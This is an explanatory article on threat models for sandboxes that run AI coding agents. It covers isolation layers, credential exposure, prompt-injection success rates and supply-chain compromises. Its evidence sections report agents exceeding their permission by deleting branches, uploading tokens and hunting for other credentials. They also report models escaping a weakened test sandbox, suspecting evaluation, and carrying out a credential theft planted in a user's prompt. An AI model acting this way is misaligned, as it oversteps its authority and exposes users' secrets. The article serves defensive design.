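# Threat model for AI agents whose sandbox runs malicious code

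## What is an agent sandbox, and what does a threat model say about it?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and run code. An agent asked to fix a failing test, for example, will read files, write and run programs, and revise its work based on the results. Nobody checks each program before it runs, so developers usually confine the programs to a sandbox, which is a restricted environment with limited access to the host machine's files, processes and network. The sandbox is often a container or a small virtual machine.

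A threat model for an agent sandbox states what its designers assume an attacker can do inside it, what they want to protect, and which parts of the system they rely on. Cloud companies faced a similar problem before coding agents existed, because they run many customers' programs on shared machines, and some of the isolation technology comes from them. *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a complication that agents add. Unlike ordinary software, which follows code paths that a programmer fixed in advance, an agent generates its actions as it goes, and the files, web pages and messages it processes can influence them.

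### How an agent runs code

The model only produces text, and a separate program, the harness, carries out the actions it requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer for the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command. The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

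Whatever a command prints becomes part of the model's next prompt, so a log file or a README can carry hidden instructions that the model then follows. This attack is called prompt injection. The model also doesn't review what each program does after it requests a command. For example, `npm install`, which downloads the packages that a JavaScript project depends on, is one tool call but may start many programs. A model's refusal to write malicious code therefore does not stop malicious code that arrives inside a package.

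Some tool calls may run outside the sandbox. Codex, for example, sandboxes only its own shell tool. Users can add other tools through MCP, a standard for connecting agents to external services, and Bolin notes that those tools have to enforce their own limits.

### Inside or outside: the two layouts

The harness can run in the same sandbox as the code or somewhere else. Chase (2026), writing for the agent-software company LangChain, calls these patterns "Agent IN Sandbox" and "Sandbox as Tool", respectively.

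```
Harness inside:    model <--> [ harness + code + files ]
Harness outside:   model <--> harness <--> [ code + files ]

                   [ ] = sandbox
```

When the harness runs inside the sandbox, the agent works much as it would on a developer's laptop, editing files directly and starting commands as neighbouring processes. Anthropic's deployment guide assumes this layout in every configuration it describes. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* calls it convenient for prototypes but lists as a drawback that the harness and the code it launches share one boundary. Hostile code may then be able to read the harness's files and memory, including the key the harness uses to call the model.

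With the harness outside, only commands and files go into the sandbox, and only results come back. Anthropic moved to this layout in a hosted service for long-running agents. According to *Scaling Managed Agents*, the company first put everything into one container and lost the whole session whenever that container failed. This was also unsafe because model-generated code ran beside credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get the model to read its own environment to expose them. In the new layout, the harness calls the sandbox like any other tool, passing it a name and an input and getting back a string.

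Running the agent loop outside the sandbox has its own risk, because the loop may be able to exempt commands from the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, originally ran the whole loop inside a virtual machine, so no outside process could grant an exemption. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has an outside process that decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can lead it to run one unprotected. Anthropic later moved Cowork's loop out of the virtual machine too, for reliability, and judged the effect on security minimal because the machine still confined the code. That judgement seems right as long as the harness never runs the model's commands outside the virtual machine.

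### Whose kernel handles the system call?

To open a file or send a packet, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls the whole machine, so a flaw in how it handles a call can give the caller that control. An escape occurs when code in a sandbox gains control of something outside it that nobody granted it. The main isolation technologies differ in which kernel receives the hostile code's calls.

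In a process sandbox, system calls from the sandboxed code go to the kernel of the host, the machine on which the sandboxes run. Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime works this way. It uses built-in Linux and macOS features to restrict which paths a command can read or write, and it sends network traffic through a proxy. The command otherwise remains an ordinary process on the host.

A container's system calls also go to the host's kernel, but its processes get their own view of the files, the process list and the network. In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) regard the seccomp filter, which refuses selected system calls, as a container's most important security boundary. By a count they cite, a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation of 2015 needed 224 to run without problems. A filter strict enough to block access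 to most of the kernel will therefore break much normal software, which is a problem for a coding agent that has to install and build whatever its project requires.

gVisor places a substitute between the container and the host. Its central program, the Sentry, answers the system calls with its own implementation, and gVisor's *Security Model* states that it passes none of them straight through. The Sentry does need the host's kernel for some work, such as reading a file that lives on the host, but it can make only a short list of calls. Hostile code would have to take over the Sentry first and then find a second flaw in the small part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can reach.

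A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, called the guest kernel. The code's calls go to this kernel, which the design treats as untrusted. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, Docker gives the agent administrator rights inside its microVMs and relies on the hypervisor, the software that separates the guest (the system inside the virtual machine) from the host. Amazon Web Services built its own microVM software, Firecracker, for its cloud. The Firecracker program separates guest from host together with KVM, a component of the host's Linux kernel. According to AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology*, the first release offered a guest only a network card, a disk and a keyboard with one button. Agache and colleagues put Firecracker at about 50,000 lines of code, against more than 1.4 million for QEMU, the general-purpose program it replaces. KVM adds 120,000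 lines, and the host's kernel still handles disk input and output, scheduling and memory management.

These technologies do not form a strict ranking of security. gVisor's developers argue in their documentation that virtualization hardware alone makes a system neither more nor less secure, since the code that imitates devices for a guest can be more complex than a simple system call. They have an interest in that conclusion, but Anthropic, which uses both technologies, agrees in its deployment guide that the strength of a virtual machine depends heavily on its hypervisor and device code.

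### The five parts of a threat model

*Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) defines the term "threat model" for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the Internet's technical standards. The definition, quoted in a message in the IETF mailing-list thread *Possible new IAB program on Internet trust model evolution*, centres on what designers assume an attacker can do against a resource, and with what information, computing power and control. For an agent sandbox, it helps to write out five parts: the assets to protect, the adversary, the adversary's powers, the trusted components and the exclusions.

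A component is "trusted" here if a guarantee fails when the component fails, whether or not anyone has good reason to be confident in it. A guarantee's trusted computing base is the set of all components it depends on. The line counts above matter because a smaller base has fewer places for a flaw that would break the guarantee.

A threat model's exclusions are easy to leave out. The textbook *SSL and TLS* warns that designers who do not say which attacks they will ignore tend to end in deadlock, trying to counter every possible threat. Under its stated threat model, gVisor aims to keep untrusted programs from exploiting the host's kernel through system calls. It leaves hardware side channels, which leak information through physical effects such as processor timing, to the host and the hardware. It also relies on the host's resource limits against programs that try to exhaust memory or processor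 time.

Agents also break a long-standing assumption of Internet engineers. As Arkko recounts in a later IETF document, the 2003 model assumes that the computers at both ends of a connection are sound and that the attacker controls the network between them. When a sandbox runs malicious code, one of the ends is hostile. The 2003 guidelines called protection in that situation extraordinarily difficult and suggested the more modest goal of designing the system so that a compromised end does as little damage as possible.

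### The running example: a dependency upgrade

A company asks a coding agent to upgrade one dependency in a private JavaScript repository. The session lasts 30 minutes. The agent clones the repository into a sandbox, installs the new version of the package, runs the tests and pushes a branch for review. The harness needs a model API key to call the language model. Cloning and pushing require a repository token, and downloading the company's private packages requires a package-registry token.

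At minute 5, a malicious install script in the new version starts to run. An install script is a program supplied by a package that npm, the JavaScript package manager, runs during installation. Versions of npm before 12 ran these scripts automatically, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains. Version 12 runs them only if a project explicitly allows it, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The company in the example had allowed this package's script because the package compiles part of itself during installation.

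All three keys and tokens are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds a copy because the service checks only the string. Anthropic had the same problem with Cowork, whose requests looked to Anthropic's servers like those of any other client. SSH keys, which are used to log in to other machines, don't have to be copied into the sandbox. Docker keeps the private key on the host and lets programs in the sandbox request signatures from it, so hostile code can misuse the key while the connection lasts but cannot steal it.

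In a conventional setup, git may keep the repository token in a plain-text file, and npm reads the registry token from `.npmrc`. Anthropic lists both among the files to exclude or clean before giving an agent access to a directory. The model API key is wherever the harness runs, so whether the script can reach it depends on the layout.

| Part | In the running example |
| --- | --- |
| Assets | The host and any other sandboxes on it; the private source code; the three credentials and the accounts behind them; the correctness of the branch that the agent pushes |
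| Adversary | The author of the install script, an outsider who has no access to the host and collects whatever the script sends out |
| Powers | From minute 5 on: run any program in the sandbox, as administrator if need be; read all its files and memory; change its files; send any network request that the sandbox's connection permits; put text in front of the model through command output |
| Trusted components | The hardware; the host's kernel and, for a microVM, the hypervisor; the harness, if it runs outside; any process outside that filters the sandbox's traffic or holds its credentials |
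| Exclusions | Hardware side channels; attempts to exhaust the machine's resources; a dishonest hosting provider; physical access |

The row of powers deliberately assumes more than a real script might achieve. Such a script might never become administrator, but a design that depends on this relies on a limit that Docker, for one, does not try to enforce. The powers also depend little on who the adversary is. Anthropic separates three sources of risk (a careless or malicious user, a misbehaving model and an outside attacker) and points out that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it in any of these cases.

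The harness is a trusted component only as a program. Ubl and Arora (2026), in *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*, written for the hosting company Vercel, explain that a team can trust its harness as it would any other backend service, but that prompt injection can change what the agent does. From minute 5 the script can forge test results and alter source files, and a harness outside the sandbox will pass both to the model unchanged.

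### Protecting the host and protecting the contents

The isolation technologies above protect the host and its other sandboxes from the code inside a sandbox. Protecting what the designers placed in the sandbox from that same code is a separate guarantee, and people often mistake the first for the second. The Firecracker announcement comes close to stating both when it describes customers' workloads as "sacred" and "malicious", meaning that nobody may touch them and that the host must defend itself against them. But it treats each workload as a unit, and in the dependency upgrade, the source code, the tokens and the malicious script all belong to the same workload.

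Docker's clone mode gives the microVM a read-only view of the developer's repository, and the agent works on a private copy, so even an administrator inside the microVM cannot alter the original. But every file in the repository remains readable, including the untracked `.env` files in which developers often keep keys. Docker warns of this in its documentation.

Ubl and Arora point out that a sandbox around both the harness and the generated code protects the wider infrastructure, but the generated code can still steal the harness's credentials. They recommend a different layout, and because Vercel sells sandboxes for it, that recommendation calls for some caution. Their point about credentials still holds, because an operating system gives two programs with the same rights access to the same files.

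Suppose the company runs the upgrade in a flawless microVM, with the harness outside and the two remaining tokens in their usual files. At minute 5 the script reads both tokens and, if the network settings allow it, sends them to its author. At minute 30 the harness destroys the microVM. The host is as clean as it was before the session, but the tokens keep working until they expire or someone revokes them.

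## Why assume that malicious code will run inside the sandbox?

In the dependency upgrade, hostile code ran through an install script, but blocking install scripts would not keep all hostile code out of the sandbox. A prompt injection can lead the model to write such code, a user can paste in instructions that call for it, and a model sometimes takes a harmful action that nobody requested. The evidence for these routes is uneven, but it is strong enough that a design shouldn't depend on keeping hostile code out.

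### Prompt injection

In May 2026 Anthropic reported that roughly 0.1% of single attack attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt them along the way, they succeeded about 5–6% of the time.

Whether 0.1% is low depends on how much hostile material the agents read. If they read 10,000 hostile documents and each has a 0.1% chance of working, 10 will work on average. Hostile documents are presumably a small share of what agents read. If one in 1,000 were hostile, agents would have to read ten million documents to encounter 10,000 hostile ones, which is a lot for one company but perhaps not for a provider with many customers.

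That expected number is correct even if the attempts influence each other, but the chance of at least one success depends on whether they do. For n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the reported figures are lower. The table shows this for Opus 4.7 and for an older model, Opus 4.5, whose results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The two models may not have faced the same attacks, so each model's figures are best compared only with what the formula gives for that model.

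| Attempts | Opus 4.5, reported | Opus 4.5, if independent | Opus 4.7, reported | Opus 4.7, if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | not given | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 5–6% | 9.5% |

Attempts on one target are not independent, because the model, task and safeguards are the same each time. Some targets resist nearly every attempt and others fail early, so later attempts are mostly on targets that have already resisted earlier ones. Attackers learn from each failure, but in these results that did not fully offset the resistance of the remaining targets. Attempts in different documents are not independent either, because an attacker who finds a text that works can copy it into thousands of files. The ten expected successes may then all come in one week.

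Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser test scenarios. It also reports that the success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection evaluation, but is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

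Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most favourable result. In auto mode, a language-model classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. But the attacks were optimised against Opus 4.7 and not adapted to the models under test. Even if all 720 attempts were independent, a true success rate of 0.4% would produce no successes about one time in twenty.

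Rates also differ between developers, so a company that changes models can't assume that the old model's rate still applies. In the same evaluation, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's comparable mode. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives failure rates from OpenAI's own tests of about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77% for instructions hidden in content that an agent processes.

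### A compromised package or tool

The install script in the running example did not depend on a mistake by the model. The compromise of Trivy in March 2026 shows that even a security tool can carry malicious code. Trivy is an open-source tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities, and many companies run it automatically whenever they build their code.

On 19 March an attacker used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of the Trivy scanner and to redirect 76 of the 77 version tags of `trivy-action`, the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service, to malicious code. Users had assumed that a version tag would keep pointing to the same code. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, reports in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that the malicious code ran before the real scan. Builds seemed to finish normally while the code collected API tokens,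 cloud credentials and SSH keys and sent them to the attacker.

GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the maintainers' advisory, says the exposure lasted about 3 hours for the scanner and 12 hours for `trivy-action`. It tells anyone who may have run a compromised version to treat every secret the build could access as exposed. On 22 March, the attacker published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a site that distributes container images. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns that customers who downloaded the affected images may have had the same kinds of secrets stolen.

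Users who had pinned `trivy-action` to an exact commit, rather than a tag, were mostly safe. However, versions from before 9 April 2025 fetched a second component, `setup-trivy`, by a tag that could be pointed at different code, so a user who had pinned a safe copy of `trivy-action` could still receive malicious code through `setup-trivy`. Checking only the packages a project names directly would have missed this.

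These accounts concern build machines, not agent sandboxes, but an agent that builds and tests software runs the same tools, often with access to the same tokens. The malicious code could collect secrets without escaping from anything because they were already on the build machine.

A package can also carry a prompt injection. The security vendor Aviatrix describes two tampered versions of Trivy's code editor extension, uploaded in late February, with hidden prompts meant to make developers' AI tools collect data. This evidence is weaker than the rest because Aviatrix's summary is short and Aqua's own timeline does not mention the extension.

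### Instructions that a user pastes in

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic ran a phishing exercise against the company's staff. The researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like a routine request from a colleague. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps, along with instructions to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic then repeated the prompt, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs.

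The 96% comes from one carefully written prompt, and the exercise did not measure how often employees fall for such messages. Defences against injection help little here because they look for actions that depart from what the user wants, and the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack, by preventing the agent from reading the credentials file or reaching the outside address.

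Better models may not close this route. The Opus 5.5 system card reports that, in agent tests without Anthropic's production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. An openly malicious request is also easier to refuse than one that looks like office work.

After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in the company's Slack until somebody pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The prompt was written to trick a person, but it could also work as a prompt injection against those agents. Anthropic added a marker string to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked the prompt up.

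### Harmful actions that nobody requested

Agents sometimes take harmful actions when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from an internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database. A fourth got an authentication error and searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens instead of asking.

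Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager because the agent was trying to finish the user's task but went beyond what the user had allowed. It distinguishes overeager actions from honest mistakes, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy, and from a model pursuing its own goals, which Anthropic had not seen in practice when it wrote the article. The log is evidence that overeager actions happen, but it does not include their rate, and its examples come from a company whose staff use agents unusually heavily.

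Anthropic has also tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%.

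These percentages are weak evidence about ordinary work, where escaping is rarely the only way to succeed. The fall is large, but Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) similarly describes that model as much less likely than recent ones to act outside its boundaries, but concedes that it still has limits.

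In its September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low", citing disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

### Why approval is not enough

Asking a person to approve each command could in principle stop a harmful action, whatever prompted it. In May, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. A controlled study that Anthropic published with the August figure is better evidence of carelessness than these rates, which could be high even if users were careful, because most commands are harmless.

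A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than an owner would, but the decline is consistent with fatigue. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

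The classifier also makes mistakes. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions by Claude, or about nine. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

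Even a perfectly attentive approver could miss malicious code in the dependency upgrade, because approving `npm install` also approves whatever scripts it starts. Auto mode's default rules explicitly allow installing packages that a project already declares. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that software that checks tool calls cannot see or control a program once it has started. It therefore recommends enforcing restrictions through the operating system, where they also apply to any programs that the first one launches.

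### Why one threat model covers all four routes

Suppose that the registry token in the running example leaves the sandbox. Any of the four routes could lead there:

| Route | How the token leaves during the dependency upgrade |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | The package's release notes contain hidden instructions, and the model writes a command that sends the token out |
| Compromised package | The install script sends the token out itself |
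| Tricked user | A developer pastes in an upgrade checklist from an impostor, and one of its steps sends the token out |
| Unprompted action | A download fails, and the agent posts its configuration, token included, to a public site to get help |

In each case, a process in the sandbox opens a file and makes a network connection. The kernel checks what that process may do, but has no information about whether an attacker, a deceived employee or an overeager model was behind the command. The threat model therefore assumes the same powers in every case, and a limit that stops the install script from reading a token also stops the agent from posting it.

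The origin of malicious code does affect how likely an attack is and how persistent it is. An outside attacker may look for flaws in the sandbox, while a mistaken agent will usually stop when its task is done. An overeager agent also has no accomplice waiting for the data, but it could still expose that data. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Designing the sandbox for a capable attacker also covers these milder cases.

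The one real difference in reach is that a prompt-injected or mistaken model can directly call tools that run outside the sandbox, such as a connector to the company's email. A malicious package can reach these tools only indirectly, by printing text that the model then follows.

### When is a weaker assumption reasonable?

Assuming that malicious code will run is too pessimistic for some of a team's own work. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) proposes matching isolation to trust. Under its scheme, code that a team wrote, reviewed and tested can run in a standard container. Build pipelines with outside dependencies need tighter system-call filters and network rules, and agents whose every step a developer reviews can run in hardened containers. Only autonomous agents need a microVM. Docker sells microVM sandboxes, so it has an interest in the last recommendation but little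 in the others.

The scale is sensible for fixed code. A nightly job that runs a team's own tests, with every dependency pinned to exact contents, runs only code that the team could have examined beforehand. But an agent working on the same repository writes new code, installs new dependency versions and reads text from outside, so "our own code" no longer describes everything that runs. Docker's position on supervised agents is also doubtful given the approval study, because it relies on developers continuing to read the commands.

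A weaker assumption may save little computing time. In the Docker article's single comparison, a build took 1 minute 45 seconds on the host and 1 minute 29 seconds in a microVM, a difference the article attributes to noise. Startup time matters more for a service that creates dozens of sandboxes a minute. A weaker assumption saves more work on upkeep. Anthropic describes sandboxing as high-maintenance because developers must configure each new capability, and its corporate customers found that their security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine.

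Another way to save effort is to still assume that malicious code will run, but leave little in the sandbox for it to steal. If an agent works on a public repository with no credentials and no network access, malicious code can do little harm, provided that the host is safe and somebody reviews the result before running it elsewhere.

If a team wants to relax a control, a separate kernel is a better candidate than the protection of credentials. NVIDIA recommends both but doesn't require them. Its mandatory controls are limits on outgoing connections and bans on writing outside the project or to the agent's configuration files. But the dependency upgrade has to contact the package registry and the repository host, so network limits alone can't guarantee that the tokens won't leak. A separate kernel helps mainly against an attacker who can exploit a flaw in the host's kernel, and stealing a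 token doesn't require such an exploit.

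## What can the malicious code reach, and why does a secret-free prompt not stop it?

The install script in the dependency upgrade can steal a token without an exploit because it runs with the same rights as the programs that need the token. Keeping every credential out of the model's prompt doesn't prevent this, because Git and npm get theirs from files, environment variables and network services, which the script can read without involving the model.

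The script can reach memory, files and network connections. How much of each it can reach depends on whether it runs as an ordinary user or as root (the administrator account) and whether the sandbox is a container or a microVM.

### Memory

An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts. Developers often pass keys to programs this way to keep the keys out of the source code. By default, a program's variables also go to every program that it starts. If the company puts its tokens in variables when it creates the sandbox, npm will receive them, and so will the install script, which can then read them from its own memory.

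Starting npm without those variables would help, but other processes may still have them. On Linux, a process can normally read the environment variables that the same user's other processes started with. Reading the rest of their memory can be harder. Ubuntu, for example, by default lets an ordinary process read the memory of only the programs it started itself, but this restriction doesn't cover the variables those other processes started with. Separate user accounts protect better because an ordinary process normally can't read the memory of another user's processes, but many sandboxes run everything under one account.

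A process running as root in the guest can read the memory of every other process there, whichever account it runs under, and can often change the guest's kernel. A design that isolates programs' memory from each other inside the guest therefore depends on the script never becoming root.

A container has its own process list, so code inside it can't see the host's processes or those of other containers. Linux divides root's authority into permissions called capabilities, and operators can weaken root in a container by removing them. Anthropic's example of a hardened container has no capabilities, runs the agent as an ordinary user, and stops programs from gaining higher rights than the user who started them. These settings make it harder for the script to reach another user's processes, but they don't separate it from git if both run under the same account.

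In a microVM, the hypervisor gives the guest its own portion of memory, and even root inside the guest can't read the host's memory unless the hypervisor or the hardware has a flaw. But root can read the memory of any program in the guest. A microVM that gives the agent root protects the host better than a strict container with separate accounts, but it may therefore do less to protect one program's secrets from another.

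Some services also save a running microVM to disk so that they can start copies of it quickly. The saved state includes the guest's memory, so every copy starts with any token that was in memory at the time, including copies for jobs that don't need the token.

### Files

Developer tools store most of their credentials in ordinary files. Besides the git and npm files in the running example, Anthropic lists the login files of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud tools, Docker's registry logins, private keys, and the configuration of clusters that run Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. Anthropic recommends copying only the source files the task needs into the sandbox, which is safer than making a whole directory available and trying to remember every file to hide.

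The platform may add its own credentials. For example, Kubernetes by default puts a token for its API in a file inside each container. The token's permissions depend on the cluster's settings, but a coding agent that only edits a repository doesn't need the token, so operators should disable this default.

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes an audit of nine agents that a healthcare technology company ran in production. One agent's shell start-up file, a script that runs whenever a command-line session opens, contained 12 API keys, including a GitHub token and credentials for AWS's model service. A second agent kept all its credentials in a configuration file that any user on the machine could read. Maiti runs a security company and reports on a single fleet, so the audit is weak evidence of how common these mistakes are. But both are ordinary, and any process on the virtual machine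 could have taken the keys.

A repository's history can also contain secrets. If a developer committed a key and later deleted it, the key no longer appears in the current files, but a full clone still includes the old version. Cloning only the latest commit leaves out most of the history, but the company should still revoke the key because anybody who cloned the repository earlier may have a copy.

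Caches and logs are easy to overlook because nobody creates them to store secrets. Package managers keep copies of the private packages they download, shells save the commands people type, and a setup log may record a repository address that contains a token. A team that excludes `.env` files but mounts a shared cache to speed up installation may expose other projects' private code.

The script can also change files. In the system Maiti describes, the harness adds workspace files containing the agent's standing instructions to the model's context at every turn, and the agent can edit those files. Malicious code with the same permissions could edit them too. It could also change a program or setting that git will use later, and so obtain a token that wasn't in the sandbox when the script first ran.

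In a container, the script can access the files in the container's image and any host directories the operator has mounted. The usual file permissions apply, so a script running as an ordinary user can't read a file that only root may open. Making the container's system files read-only prevents lasting changes to them, but it doesn't stop the script from reading them.

In a microVM, the script can reach the guest's virtual disks and any directories that the host shares with it. Whether file permissions restrict it depends on the service. AWS warns that on the persistent file systems of AgentCore, its hosted service for running agents, permissions are stored but not enforced within a session. Every access check succeeds because the agent is the microVM's only user. Restricting a key file to its owner, as security guides usually advise, would not protect it there.

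### Network connections

An allowlist limits which destinations the sandbox may contact, and therefore where the script can send what it finds. The script can still send data out of the sandbox, because any allowed destination can receive it.

The install script can also contact services inside the sandbox. A test database or development server often listens only on the machine's internal address, and developers may not set a password because outsiders can't connect. The script can connect because it runs on the same machine. If the harness runs in the same sandbox and has a control port, the script may be able to reach that port too.

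Operators can give a sandbox access to an outside service by mounting a Unix socket, a connection point between processes on one machine that appears as a file. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) lists forwarded sockets, environment variables and files as the usual ways agents receive secrets. The paper describes forwarded SSH signing, which Docker uses, as too broad because misuse is hard to limit. In the paper's own system, the agent can request only specific remote commands on servers approved in advance, and the system runs those commands itself.

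The socket that controls Docker is much more dangerous. A program that can use it can usually start a new container with access to the host's files, so mounting the socket in a sandbox largely removes the isolation.

A container normally has its own network interface and internal address. Anthropic's hardened example removes all external network access and leaves one mounted socket, which leads to a proxy outside the container, so name lookups and direct connections from inside fail. If an operator instead lets the container share the host's network, for convenience or speed, the script can reach the host's local services as though it ran on the host.

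The equivalent design for a microVM has no external network interface either. The guest reaches the proxy through vsock, a direct channel between a virtual machine and its host. Here the choice between container and microVM matters less than how the operator connects the sandbox.

### The metadata service

Programs that run in a cloud often need access to the provider's storage or databases. To avoid storing a permanent key on each machine, the operator can give the machine a role, which is a named set of permissions. A program on the machine then requests temporary credentials for that role from the metadata service, which the provider runs at an internal address. Nobody has to copy a key into a file, and the credentials expire on their own.

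The service identifies the machine and not the program, so git, a test suite and a malicious install script running on the same machine can all get the same credentials. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code inside one of AgentCore's virtual machines can obtain the role's credentials this way. This source of credentials remains available in every network mode, even when the sandbox is cut off from the internet. AWS gives a similar warning about instances that run several agents, and advises customers not to let agents share a session if they should be isolated from one another.

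Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that in September 2026 the security company BeyondTrust described how untrusted input could run code in an AgentCore sandbox and obtain the credentials of the sandbox's role, even though the microVM's isolation held. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) confirms one of the two flaws that allowed the code to run.

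The harm from such a theft depends on what the role permits. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* reports a separate finding by the security firm Zenity Labs. An attacker who could prompt an agent in AgentCore could make it reveal its temporary credentials. The default role was so broad that these credentials gave access to the source code and stored conversations of other agents in the same account and region. Zenity reported the problem to AWS in December 2025. By February 2026 AWS had moved AgentCore to a stricter version of the metadata service, but the excessive permissions remained until at least September.

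The stricter version requires a program to get a session token before it can request credentials. This stops an attacker who can only trick another program into sending a simple request, but code running on the machine can make both requests itself. Narrowing the role would therefore have helped more against a malicious install script than changing the protocol.

AWS's example of a well-scoped role permits only reading and writing objects in one named storage area. Hostile code with that role could still read or overwrite those objects, but it couldn't look at other agents. If the job needs no cloud access, as with the dependency upgrade, the sandbox should have no role.

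A container on a cloud machine can often reach that machine's metadata service and get the host's credentials. The host's role may be much broader than one the operator would have given the agent. Operators can block containers from reaching the service, and should do so unless the sandboxed job needs it. With a microVM, the operator or provider decides whether the guest has a metadata service and which role's credentials it provides, but that decision again applies to everything in the guest, including the malicious code.

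### The path of one token

During the dependency upgrade, the repository token passes through several places between the company's secret store and GitHub. The table lists them for a conventional setup, in which git runs inside the sandbox and the harness runs outside it.

| Place with a readable copy | When the copy exists | Can the install script read it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's secret store, once it decrypts the token | When the platform requests the token | Only if the sandbox has a login for the store |
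| The sandbox's environment variables | From minute 0 | Yes |
| Git's credential file, or the repository address in git's settings | From the clone onwards | Yes |
| The memory of git and its helper programs | During the clone and again during the push | Yes at the push, if the script has left a program running with sufficient rights |
| Set-up logs | From the clone onwards, if a program prints the token | Yes, if the log is in the sandbox |
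| The prompt and the saved conversation | Only if a user or a command's output puts the token there | Not directly |
| GitHub's servers | At each request | No |

The company may be able to avoid some of these copies, for example by supplying the token when git requests it instead of storing it in an environment variable. But as long as git authenticates with the token from inside the sandbox, git's memory must hold a copy. The encrypted connection to GitHub protects the token in transit, but git needs the readable token before it can encrypt it.

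The prompt is one of the table's seven rows, and in a careful setup the token never appears there. The model can request a push without knowing the token, just as a developer can push without remembering it. A secret-free prompt therefore removes an unnecessary copy of the token but leaves the copies needed for the work.

OpenAI's Codex had such a path. BeyondTrust's *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise* reports that a cloud task's container received a GitHub token when it cloned the repository. The web portal masked the token in the log it showed users, but the container used the real token in git's settings. The token was gone by the time the agent ran.

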